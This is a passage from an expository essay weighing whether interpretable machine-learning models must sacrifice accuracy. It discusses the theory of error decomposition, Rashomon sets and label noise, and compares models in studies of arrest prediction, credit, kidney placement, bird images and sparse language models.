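She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because in practice people improve their data as they go. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from records going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is a single case without a control group, and a team with a black box could also have cleaned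 its data, though probably with more difficulty.

A chart without data doesn't show that the trade-off is a myth either, and part of it is true by definition.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid having to define interpretability. They assume that someone has already judged which models in a large class H are interpretable, and they study what happens when a training program may choose only from those. Let L(f) be the share of all future cases that a model f gets wrong. Every interpretable model is also in H, so

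lowest L(f) in H ≤ lowest L(f) among the interpretable models in H

Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model can't beat the best model overall. But the two can be equal, just as the tallest person in a town can also be the tallest person in the country. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) makes the same point that accuracy and interpretability trade off only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. In that case, a user who chooses an interpretable model loses some accuracy.

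In practice nobody gets the best model in a class. A training program sees a limited number of cases and picks a model that fits them, and that model may do worse on new cases. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split the error of a trained model into two parts:

error = lowest error in the class + extra error from choosing on limited data

Statisticians call the first part approximation error and the second estimation error. Restricting the class of models can never reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training cases by luck.

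Suppose the lowest possible error is 12% for a lender's interpretable models and 10% for its networks, and that with 1,000 past loans the estimation errors are 1 point and 4 points. Standard theory gives a limit on estimation error that halves when the amount of data quadruples. If the actual errors follow it, the totals are:

| Past loans | Interpretable model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 + 1 = 13% | 10 + 4 = 14% |
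| 4,000 | 12 + 0.5 = 12.5% | 10 + 2 = 12% |
| 16,000 | 12 + 0.25 = 12.25% | 10 + 1 = 11% |

The interpretable model outperforms the network with 1,000 loans, even though a better network exists. With 4,000 loans the network is ahead, and its lead approaches 2 points as the data grow. The interpretable model's advantage is therefore temporary when it comes only from having little data, and a large bank may not see it at all.

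This reasoning is less reliable for deep networks than for older methods. The limit on estimation error depends on a class's capacity, roughly how many different patterns its models can fit, and deep networks have enormous capacity. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, describes experiments in which networks memorised random labels for images, although such networks predict well when trained on the true labels. He also describes "double descent", in which the error on new cases falls as a network grows, then rises, then falls again. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can do much better than the worst case in their theory. A lender therefore can't infer from a network's size that it will predict worse than a simple model on a small dataset.

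A computer may also fail to find an accurate interpretable model even when one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Such a rule is easy to read, but even if one fits the data perfectly, finding it is hard in the same way as finding a small circuit.

A computer can quickly find an equivalent rule written as a long list of checks, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. With 20 yes/no features, there are 40 possible conditions and 40³ = 64,000 possible checks, so the list may be far too long to read. The lender could then end up with an unreadable model even though an equally accurate, readable one exists.

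This is again a worst case, and some searches are fast. The program that found Rudin's three-rule model for predicting arrests took less than a minute on the Florida data, because its designers had proved theorems that let it skip most possible rule lists. Still, failing to find a good simple model is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Many models that predict about equally well

None of this gives a reason to expect the gap to be small. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, look for one in the number of good models. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The Rashomon set of a class H contains every model f in H for which

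L(f) ≤ L(f*) + γ

where f* is the best model in the class and γ is a small margin, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that belongs to this set.

They argue that if many different models are nearly as good as the best, at least one of them is probably simple. They prove a version of this for an imaginary case in which the simple models are scattered at random among the others. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the Rashomon set. If 526 of the models are simple, the chance that at least one simple model is in the set is above 99%. If only 0.1% of the class is in the set, it takes about ten times as many simple models to reach the same chance.

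Semenova and colleagues call the random scattering artificial, and their measurements suggest that it can't support the argument in practice. They estimated Rashomon ratios on 38 public datasets, using decision trees with up to seven splits in a row. The ratios they count as large are about 10^-37 or 10^-38 percent. At ratios that small, someone would need more than 10^39 randomly scattered simple models to be confident of finding a good one, far more than the number of three-rule lists a lender could write with a few dozen features.

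Another of their theorems relies on closeness between models instead of chance. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model with nearly the same outputs, and that a small change in outputs changes the error only slightly. Under these assumptions, a larger Rashomon set must contain more simple models.

This is more realistic because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. For example, a series of flat steps can approximate a curve. But a close match may take thousands of steps, and then the substitute isn't simple. The conclusion also depends mostly on the closeness assumption. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour that is nearly as accurate, then an accurate simple model exists, however few other good models there are. A large Rashomon set helps mainly because it contains more good models that a simple model could be close to.

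The experiments give the idea some support. On all the datasets with large Rashomon ratios, five methods ranging from logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) to random forests came within about 5 points of each other. But the methods sometimes also performed alike when the measured ratio was small, so similar performance does not guarantee a large ratio. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb based on these results: if several different kinds of algorithm perform similarly, a simpler model may do as well. This test is easy to run, but a difference of 5 points is large enough that it could lose a bank a lot of money.

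### How noise shrinks the gap

The argument is stronger when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the recorded facts don't determine them. Two loan applicants may have identical records, yet one repays and the other loses her job and defaults.

Suppose a simple rule disagrees with the best possible prediction in 5% of cases. If there is no noise, the best prediction is always right, so the rule is wrong in those cases and loses 5 points of accuracy. Now suppose that outcomes flip 30% of the time, so that even the best prediction is right in only 70% of cases. Where the rule disagrees with it, the rule is right 30% of the time. It loses 40 points of accuracy in 5% of the cases, and 5% × 0.4 is 2 points overall. In general,

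accuracy lost = d × (1 − 2ρ)

where d is the share of cases in which the rule disagrees with the best prediction and ρ is how often outcomes flip.

| Outcomes that flip | Best possible accuracy | Simple rule's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| 20% | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| 30% | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

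*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. If that noise were spread evenly, the rule would lose 4.2 points at 8% noise and 1.15 points at 38.5%.

The formula also shows how noise enlarges the Rashomon set. With a margin of 2 points and no noise, the set contains only models that disagree with the best prediction in at most 2% of cases. When 30% of outcomes flip, that limit rises to 5%.

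Although the gap in accuracy is smaller, the rule matches the best prediction no more closely than before. The two still give different answers on 50 of 1,000 applications. The rule also loses the same share of the possible improvement over a coin toss, which is right half the time. The best prediction improves on a coin toss by 50 points without noise and by 20 points when 30% of outcomes flip. The rule falls short by 5 of the 50 points or 2 of the 20, which is a tenth in both cases. At that noise level, a bank that decides a million applications would make 20,000 more mistakes with the rule, which it may or may not accept in exchange for a model its staff can read.

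Noise has a further effect, because it makes complex models harder to train. Semenova and colleagues describe it as a path with four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong with probability e, the variance is e × (1 − e), which is 0 for a perfect model and 0.21 for one that is wrong 30% of the time.
2. A model's error on the training data then becomes a less reliable guide to its error on new cases.
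3. Analysts notice this when they test a model on data they held back from training, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is nearly as good as the best one.

Their experiments support the later steps. On four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as they added noise, and on 19 datasets the Rashomon ratio was larger in simpler classes. The ratio rises largely because a simpler class leaves out a huge number of bad complex models, so a higher ratio does not by itself mean that there are more good models. But they also found that models in the Rashomon set tended to disagree more as noise increased, which suggests that the set becomes more varied.

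*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that noise forces analysts to simplify even when a complex process produced the data. A simple model's success is therefore not evidence that the process is simple. Rudin's three rules might predict arrests as well as any other model without showing why people are arrested.

### Breiman and Hoadley in 2001

The statistician Leo Breiman, who coined the term "Rashomon effect", believed in the trade-off. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) discusses Breiman's 2001 paper, which divided statisticians into two cultures. One culture tries to model the process that generated the data, usually with simple equations. The other, which Breiman favoured, judges a model only by how well it predicts.

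Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against the first culture. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual tests, and reach different conclusions about how nature works. Neither can then justifiably claim that her model describes the real process. But Breiman also thought that accurate prediction generally required complicated models, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His own random forests predicted better by combining many trees, but this made them unreadable.

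Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, replied that his models were both accurate and interpretable. His models that used 27 to 36 facts about an applicant all did equally well on test data, and making them more complex didn't help. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

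Rudin thinks it was the norm. She attributes Breiman's observation to the simple models he had in mind, linear models and the trees that CART produced. In a linear model, the risk of arrest has to change at a constant rate with age. A generalised additive model, a sum of one-feature curves, can let the risk fall with age and then level off, and people can still read it. CART, which Breiman helped to develop, builds a tree by adding one question at a time and does not look for the best tree overall. His B was therefore a grade for the trees CART could find, and a better tree of the same size may have existed. Computers in 1984 were too slow for a thorough search, but current programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

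This is a good explanation of how Breiman could have overestimated the trade-off. But Hoadley's evidence came from one company in one industry, and a network with 2,000 weights is tiny by current standards. The exchange shows that the trade-off is not universal, but it can't show how common the trade-off is.

Rudin also makes a stronger claim, that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally can't exist together. As she acknowledges, this requires simple models that can approximate the complex ones well enough. Otherwise, there can be many good models with no simple ones among them. Elton mentions networks trained to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The networks were equally accurate, but visualisations of how they reached their answers differed, even between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The existence of many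 such networks is no reason to expect that one of the good models would be simple.

### Images, text and tasks with little noise

In the loss formula, noise reduces the gap for a given amount of disagreement between the simple rule and the best prediction, but frequent disagreement can still leave a large gap. A single pixel, or a hundredth of a second of sound, means very little by itself, so a short rule about pixels or sound levels may disagree with the best prediction in far more than 5% of cases. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from chest X-rays which patients will die within a year, and a short pixel rule disagrees with the best prediction in 40% of cases. Even if 30% of the outcomes flip, the gap is 40% × 0.4, or 16 points.

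Many tasks with images and text also have little noise. Rudin notes that a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that deep networks dominate such tasks. On these tasks, the simple model may also lose its advantage on small datasets. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that when a class of models contains a nearly perfect one, quadrupling the data can cut the class's estimation error to a quarter instead of a half. A simple class whose best model still makes many errors doesn't get this benefit.

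Elton agrees with Rudin that no rigorous analysis supports a general trade-off, but he sees much evidence for one. The best systems in many fields are deep networks, and even heavily compressed models that do well on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, need at least 100,000 adjustable numbers. He expects networks trained on messy data to be messy too. His argument is persuasive for images and language but barely applies to a lender's table with 20 columns.

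The amount of noise in the lender's table isn't fixed either. Noise here means the variation in outcomes that the recorded facts can't predict, so it depends on what the lender records. If the lender starts recording daily account balances, some defaults that used to look random may become predictable. A complex model might use the new data better than a points table, and the gap between them, once close to zero, could grow.

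For images, Rudin proposes building interpretability into the network. She describes one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. The comparisons are part of the computation, so they aren't a post hoc explanation. But the earlier layers, which produce the numbers being compared, still work as they do in an ordinary deep network. A user can see which heads the network treated as similar but not why. If this network counts as interpretable, interpretable models can identify birds about as accurately as black-box models. Otherwise, the gap in accuracy could be large.

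In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as still contentious. They report that one side argues people seldom observe it in practice, largely because interpretability has no objective measure. Rossberg and colleagues measure one aspect of interpretability by asking people to rate how well they understand each input feature, and then favor highly rated features when they build a model. These ratings capture something that counting a model's rules misses, since a patient can't follow even a three-rule list if it refers to blood tests she has never heard of. But people may understand each feature and still be unable to follow how a model combines them.

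*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The study also found that the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. If both findings often hold, a lender that replaced its network with an interpretable model might lose no accuracy but gain little understanding.

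## Measured accuracy of interpretable and black-box models

The accuracy a lender or hospital loses by using an interpretable model depends on the data. The direct way to measure this loss is to train an interpretable model and a black-box model on the same cases and test both on new ones. Researchers have done this many times with tables, in which each row is a person or thing and each column is a fact about it. Comparisons on images are rarer, and for language there is hardly anything to compare.

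### Arrests and manhole fires

A program called CORELS found Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares CORELS rule lists with COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use, on data from Florida. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested a rule list on each part after learning it from the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of arrest within two years. The rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases on average and COMPAS in 66.0%. Results typically varied by almost 2 percentage points between parts, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate.

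This is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about deep networks. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Experts also designed it by hand, whereas CORELS learned from the same Florida records that supplied the test cases. Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predict new arrests about equally well, however one defines a new arrest. That comparison bears more directly on whether complexity improves accuracy.

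Among people who were not arrested again, the rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted an arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. This disparity is one reason people criticise COMPAS. Unlike COMPAS's secret score, the rule lists let anyone see which rules produced the disparity.

Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York's electricity grid, and she found differences of at most 1% between algorithms. Rudin reports that boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, did no better than logistic regression, and neither did support vector machines, another kind of complex model.

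An older survey supports the same conclusion. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Hand found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, and a complex model cuts a lender's errors from 20% to 10%, a simple model with 90% of its power would cut them to 11%. But the survey is more than 20 years old, and both kinds of model have improved since.

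### Interpretable models compared with each other

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. They used nine methods on the 137 datasets where the task is to predict a number, such as a price, and seven on the 79 where the task is to answer yes or no.

When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines did best. These models add up one curve per feature, learned by boosting, and the user can include terms for a few pairs of features. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. On yes/no tasks, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead. Naive Bayes, an old method, did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking.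 Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much the classes overlap. This worked for predicting numbers but not for yes/no tasks. A lender that wants an interpretable model to predict defaults therefore can't look up which kind to use and has to try several.

Rudin blamed Breiman's low estimate of decision trees on CART, which adds one question at a time. Billa and colleagues compared trees grown this way with trees from a program that searches for the best one. On these datasets, the search took about a hundred times as long and produced much smaller trees, which were easier to read. They predicted about as well as the trees grown one question at a time, though slightly less accurately.

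Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets, but its relative performance declined as the number of cases grew. Billa and colleagues attribute the decline to a selection rule that kept the formulas short even when the data could support longer ones. The pattern is consistent with a restricted class of models having low estimation error but higher approximation error.

The study includes no black-box models, so it can't measure the accuracy gap between them and interpretable models. Billa and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But that comparison covered fewer datasets and concentrated on generalised additive models.

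### Black boxes for tables have improved

Many comparisons use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts loan defaults, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Suppose two defaulters have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three borrowers who repaid have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly and gets only 0.4 against 0.6 wrong, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks applicants, regardless of the score at which the lender starts refusing them, so it doesn't count wrong decisions.

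For years, the leading black-box models for tabular data were boosted trees, built with programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost. Their newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are deep networks pretrained on many tables. A lender can give such a network its past loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without updating its weights.

TabArena, a public ranking of methods for tabular data, shows how quickly tabular foundation models have advanced. Its organisers chose its 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developers of TabPFN, one of these models. The ranking includes explainable boosting machines and logistic regression, as *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) shows. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the ranking, TabPFNv2, an early tabular foundation model, ranked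 below the best versions of boosted trees. By September 2026, none of the top ten methods was interpretable. Each was either a tabular foundation model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), also by TabPFN's developers.

TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, which counts wins but not their margins. TabPFN-3.5 is rated 130 points above a leading automatic system, so by the usual Elo formula it should win about 68% of their comparisons. Every win could be by a tiny margin, so the ranking doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose with an interpretable model.

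*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of them. Defaults are noisy, and Rudin wrote in 2025 that huge neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and couldn't. This result counts against the claim that they couldn't, though all 13 wins could be small. CatBoost is also a black box, so the comparison doesn't include an interpretable model, which a lender might prefer. But if an interpretable model used to match boosted trees on such data, it is probably now slightly behind TabPFN-3.

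On a breast cancer dataset in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a version of TabPFN had an AUC of 0.885, ahead of logistic regression at 0.852, CatBoost at 0.830, a random forest at 0.820 and XGBoost at 0.773. A hospital that had tested only the last four would have concluded that logistic regression, the interpretable model, was also the most accurate. On another dataset, logistic regression scored a perfect 1 and the same version of TabPFN scored 0.952. Each dataset had a single test set, so chance may explain some of these differences.

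### What additive models miss

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, show more clearly where a gap in accuracy comes from. They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 datasets. Eight of these had yes/no outcomes, including diabetes, heart disease, spam and wine quality. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917. A sum of one-feature curves, fitted to the same data, scored 0.900, and a linear model scored 0.883. Of every 1,000 pairs of one yes case and one no case, the black boxes put about 83 in the wrong order, the curves 100 and the linear model 117.

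Allowing curves instead of straight lines therefore closed half of the gap. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions between features. The "exclusive or" network is an extreme example, because the effect of each input reverses when the other is on. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, these effects cancel out, so the best curve for each input is flat and a model that adds the curves can do no better than chance.

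Post hoc methods such as SHAP can produce a curve showing how each feature affects a black box's output. To test what a user could learn from these explanations, Selbæk and Hammer added up the curves and used the sum as a predictor. With SHAP, it scored 0.895, nearly as good as the curves fitted directly to the data. They also prove that if the features are independent, the best possible summary of this kind omits exactly the interactions. A lender that explains a black box to applicants with one curve per feature therefore keeps the black box's extra accuracy, but the explanation leaves out the part of the model that produces that accuracy.

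The gap of 0.017 only approximates the accuracy gap between the best models of each kind. The black-box figure is an average of four models, so the best one for each dataset would probably score higher. An interpretable model with terms for a few pairs of features might also do better than the curves. Selbæk and Hammer excluded datasets made up mostly of yes/no features, including one on credit.

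### Placing donated kidneys

In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover from dead donors are never transplanted. The organisations that place them must normally offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and the kidney deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They sometimes depart from this order to save a kidney, which is unfair to the patients they skip. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues built models to predict which kidneys a patient would accept within the first 100 offers (*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, 2026). They trained and adjusted the models on about 122,000 kidneys and tested them on 21,574 others.

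XGBoost was the most accurate model, classifying 81.5% of the test kidneys correctly. A single decision tree classified 78.8% correctly, and a standard score of kidney quality 73.9%. Answering "yes" for every kidney would have been correct 65.5% of the time.

Pollack and colleagues then combined the tree with 80 rules that they extracted from a random forest. For each group of kidneys, the tree or rule gives a range for the chance of early acceptance. One rule, for example, covers kidneys with very poor quality scores, a lot of scarring and damaged blood vessels, and puts the chance at 2% to 6%. The system uses this range to decide whether to keep a kidney in the normal order. They set the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the order at 1 and the cost of needlessly moving an easy one at 0.5. If p is the chance of early acceptance, the expected costs are

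keeping it in order: 1 − p

moving it out of order: 0.5 × p

These are equal when p is 2/3. The tree or a rule therefore recommends an action only if its whole range lies on one side of 2/3. If neither the tree nor the rules are confident, or they disagree, the system defers the decision. A person is meant to make deferred decisions, but in the tests XGBoost made them.

The rules settled 93.5% of the cases, and XGBoost decided the rest. The combined system classified 80.2% of the kidneys correctly, which Pollack and colleagues put at 1.4 percentage points below XGBoost alone, or about 300 kidneys. The average cost per kidney was 9.1% higher. This figure is larger than the accuracy gap partly because it is relative to a small base. XGBoost alone is wrong only 18.5% of the time, so another 1.4 points of error is a substantial relative increase. The combined system also made more of the higher-cost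 mistake, leaving hard-to-place kidneys in the normal order.

About three quarters of the gap comes from the 14% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the forest's rules were confident:

| Who was confident | Kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the tree and the forest's rules | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest's rules | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
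| Neither, or they disagreed | 1,393 | deferred | 70.4% |

When the tree and the rules agreed, they were 0.4 points less accurate than XGBoost. If the system had left every other case to XGBoost, it would have used readable rules for 79% of the kidneys and been only about 0.3 points less accurate than XGBoost alone.

When only the tree or only the rules were confident, XGBoost was more accurate than the system, by about 9 points in one group and 5 points in the other. Pollack and colleagues suggest that outcomes in these groups may be inherently harder to predict, so a more complex model could do little to help, but XGBoost evidently used some predictive patterns that the rules missed.

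The 1.4-point gap in accuracy may also matter more than its size suggests. Of 2,738 reasonably good kidneys that were discarded in the past, the system would have recommended moving 1,920 out of order, and XGBoost 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the extra 159 kidneys patients would have accepted, but a hospital deciding whether to give up the accuracy should check which errors make up the difference.

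The comparisons on tables with a measured score for each side are:

| Task | Interpretable model | Black box | Measure | Interpretable | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest within two years | Rule lists | COMPAS (secret) | Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | TabPFN | AUC | 0.852 | 0.885 |
| Eight yes/no datasets | Sum of curves | Average of four | AUC | 0.900 | 0.917 |
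| Kidney placement | Single tree | XGBoost | Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.815 |
| Kidney placement | Rules, 6.5% deferred | XGBoost | Accuracy | 0.802 | 0.815 |

In every comparison with a complex black box, the interpretable model scores lower, but by less than 0.04. These few cases can't establish a typical gap, since researchers chose them for different purposes. But they are evidence against both the claim that interpretable models always match black boxes on tabular data and the claim that they predict far worse.

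### Readable rules for the easy cases

The kidney system is a hybrid, a model that answers some cases with readable rules and passes the others to a black box. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, study how to build such models from decision trees. The easiest way starts with an ordinary tree, which sorts cases into groups called leaves and gives every case in a leaf the same answer. The builder then decides, for each leaf, whether to keep that answer or defer to the black box. She defers if

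black box's errors + λ × cases in the leaf < tree's errors

where λ is the price she puts on leaving a case without a readable answer.

Suppose a leaf contains 100 past loan applicants, of whom 70 repaid and 30 defaulted. The tree predicts repayment for all of them and makes 30 errors, while the black box makes 12. With a deferral penalty of 0.1 per applicant, deferring to the black box gives a total loss of 12 + 10 = 22, which is less than 30, so the model defers. With a penalty of 0.2, the total loss from deferring is 12 + 20 = 32, so the tree keeps the leaf.

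Raising the penalty for using the black box makes the tree answer more cases, but usually lowers accuracy. On average over 15 datasets, models were 85.4% accurate when the tree had to answer at least a quarter of the cases, 85.1% for at least half and 83.9% for at least three quarters. The researchers had reduced every feature to yes/no answers, for instance by splitting ages at the median, which discarded information that could have helped the trees.

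More sophisticated methods, which account for the option to defer while growing the tree, did no better on average. The exception was a set of artificial problems that resemble "exclusive or". A program that adds one question at a time does poorly on these because no single question helps. For example, the output is 1 in half of the cases whether x1 is on or off. A program that searches whole trees can find one that solves the problem by asking about both inputs.

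When a hybrid's tree decides a case, the path through the tree fully determines the answer, so that path is certain to be a faithful explanation, unlike most post hoc explanations. When the tree defers a case to the black box, an applicant who is then refused can see why her case was deferred, but not why the black box refused her. Deferred cases are also likely to be the harder ones, in which the decision could most easily be wrong. A bank could therefore explain 90% of its decisions and still leave unexplained many of the refusals that people would want to challenge.

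### Birds

A rule about single pixels means nothing to people, so researchers have to choose what the readable part of an image model should refer to. A concept bottleneck model first uses a deep network to detect features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the species from those features alone. Schwartz and colleagues note that such models tend to be less accurate than unrestricted black boxes. The second step is often a neural network too, so how the model predicts the species from the named features may also be unreadable.

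They replaced this second step with a decision tree that could defer to a black box working directly on the pixels. The task was to tell apart 200 species of bird using 112 named features. The usual network for the second step has about 60,000 adjustable numbers, while the tree used at most eight questions per image. To match that network's accuracy, the tree had to pass 43% of the images to the black box, and it classified the other 57% itself. The hybrid was therefore as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but this doesn't show that it matched the black box.

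Even for the 57%, only the last step is readable. The tree may show that the model chose a species because of a red crown and a short bill, but a deep network decided that the crown was red. If that network was responding to something in the background, the tree's path would look sensible but the answer would be wrong. An expert could catch this by checking each feature against the picture, which is easier than checking the network.

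Rudin's prototype network, which compares parts of a bird with parts of training pictures, was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. Its prototypes only have to be pieces of pictures that the network scores as similar, so it is less constrained than a concept bottleneck, which has to use features that people chose in advance. A builder who requires less readability should expect to lose less accuracy. A comparison of these two kinds of model would need to cover how much each one lets a user understand as well as how often it is right.

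### Language models with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an attempt by researchers at OpenAI to make language models easier to understand. They trained "sparse" models with most weights forced to be zero, so that each unit had far fewer connections than in an ordinary, or "dense", model. The researchers gave both kinds of model simple tasks and searched each model for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well.

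They also deleted only the circuits, and the sparse models then did the tasks much worse. The models therefore relied on these circuits, which the search for sufficient circuits could not show by itself.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. Many of the non-zero weights in sparse models had a role that the researchers could describe and test, far more than in a dense model. How far Boge was right that weights lack content therefore seems to depend on how the network is trained.

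These models are far less capable than the best language models, and nobody appears to have built an interpretable model that comes close. The follow-up says only that sparse models keep "some language modeling capability", and the dense model it used for comparison has about 70 million weights, while large modern models have billions. The finding about circuits shows that a sparse model can be easier to read than a dense one that predicts text equally well, but it doesn't show how big or expensive a sparse model would have to be to match a frontier model, or whether one could.

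The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. If this worked on a large scale, a user could keep using the capable dense model and study the readable sparse one. But the sparse model would be a post hoc explanation of the dense one, and someone would have to check its fidelity.

The accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models for language is unknown because there is no interpretable model to compare. A hospital that wants software to summarise doctors' notes can choose among black boxes or have a person write the summaries, but it can't give up a few points of accuracy to get an interpretable model.

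### What the comparisons leave out

A model's score depends on how much effort the researchers put into it. Kraus and colleagues found that an interpretable model they had invented could predict better than the explainable boosting machine, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues later found that the explainable boosting machine was often ahead. They attribute the difference to tuning, because Kraus and colleagues hadn't let the explainable boosting machine use pairs of features. If a restriction like this can reverse the order of two interpretable models, it could also create or hide a gap of 0.02 between an interpretable model and a black box. Billa and colleagues imposed limits too, including a maximum of six questions in a row for decision trees.

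They set that limit to keep the trees readable, which raises the problem of what counts as interpretable. They measured the size of trees in nodes and of linear models in terms, but found no way to compare a tree with a formula. Another method they counted as interpretable bases each prediction on the most similar past cases. This procedure is easy to understand, but when the data has 50 columns, a person may not be able to see why two cases count as similar.

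The size of the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models depends on which models count as interpretable. In the kidney study, the gap is 0.076 if only the single quality score counts, 0.027 if a decision tree also counts, and 0.014 if a tree combined with 80 further rules and a few deferrals counts. Anyone who reports one of these numbers as the accuracy lost by requiring interpretability is making an assumption about how much a person should have to read.

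Most comparisons also assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Billa and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, for example by training models without the highest quarter of values and then testing their predictions of those values. The same methods remained the most accurate, but decision trees did worse relative to the others. A hospital whose patients change would need a similar test that also includes black-box models.

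People make mistakes when they enter data. Rudin points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record, compared with about 3% for a rule list that uses only age, sex and earlier offences. Not every error changes the score, but a test that gives both models the same clean data can't detect this difference.

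A fixed dataset also rules out improvements that a readable model can prompt. In the New York project, for example, power engineers commented on the logistic regressions and helped Rudin's team correct its data.

A further problem in the kidney study is that the data record what people did, not what they should have done. Its models learned from past refusals, so a model scores well if it predicts that patients and doctors will repeat them. Because the rules are readable, Pollack and colleagues could have a language model compare 113 of them with the medical literature. The language model recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight concern kidneys with a sudden injury, which recent studies suggest can work well after a transplant. The audit was exploratory, and doctors would have to confirm its suggestions. If they did, reversing those rules might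 lower the system's measured accuracy but improve decisions.

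## Experiments on people who use or judge AI decisions

Power engineers in New York helped Rudin's team correct its data because they could read the team's models. Supporters of interpretable models hope that doctors, judges and loan officers will similarly catch mistakes by seeing how a model works and overruling it when it makes no sense. Experimenters have tested this by giving people a model's advice, varying what else they see, and recording what they do.

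These experiments measure at least three different things. A loan officer understands a model if she can tell what it will output for a new applicant. She catches its errors if she overrules it when it is wrong. She accepts its decisions if she follows them, whether they are right or wrong. Anything that makes her accept more decisions of both kinds will also make her catch fewer errors.

### One price model, open and closed

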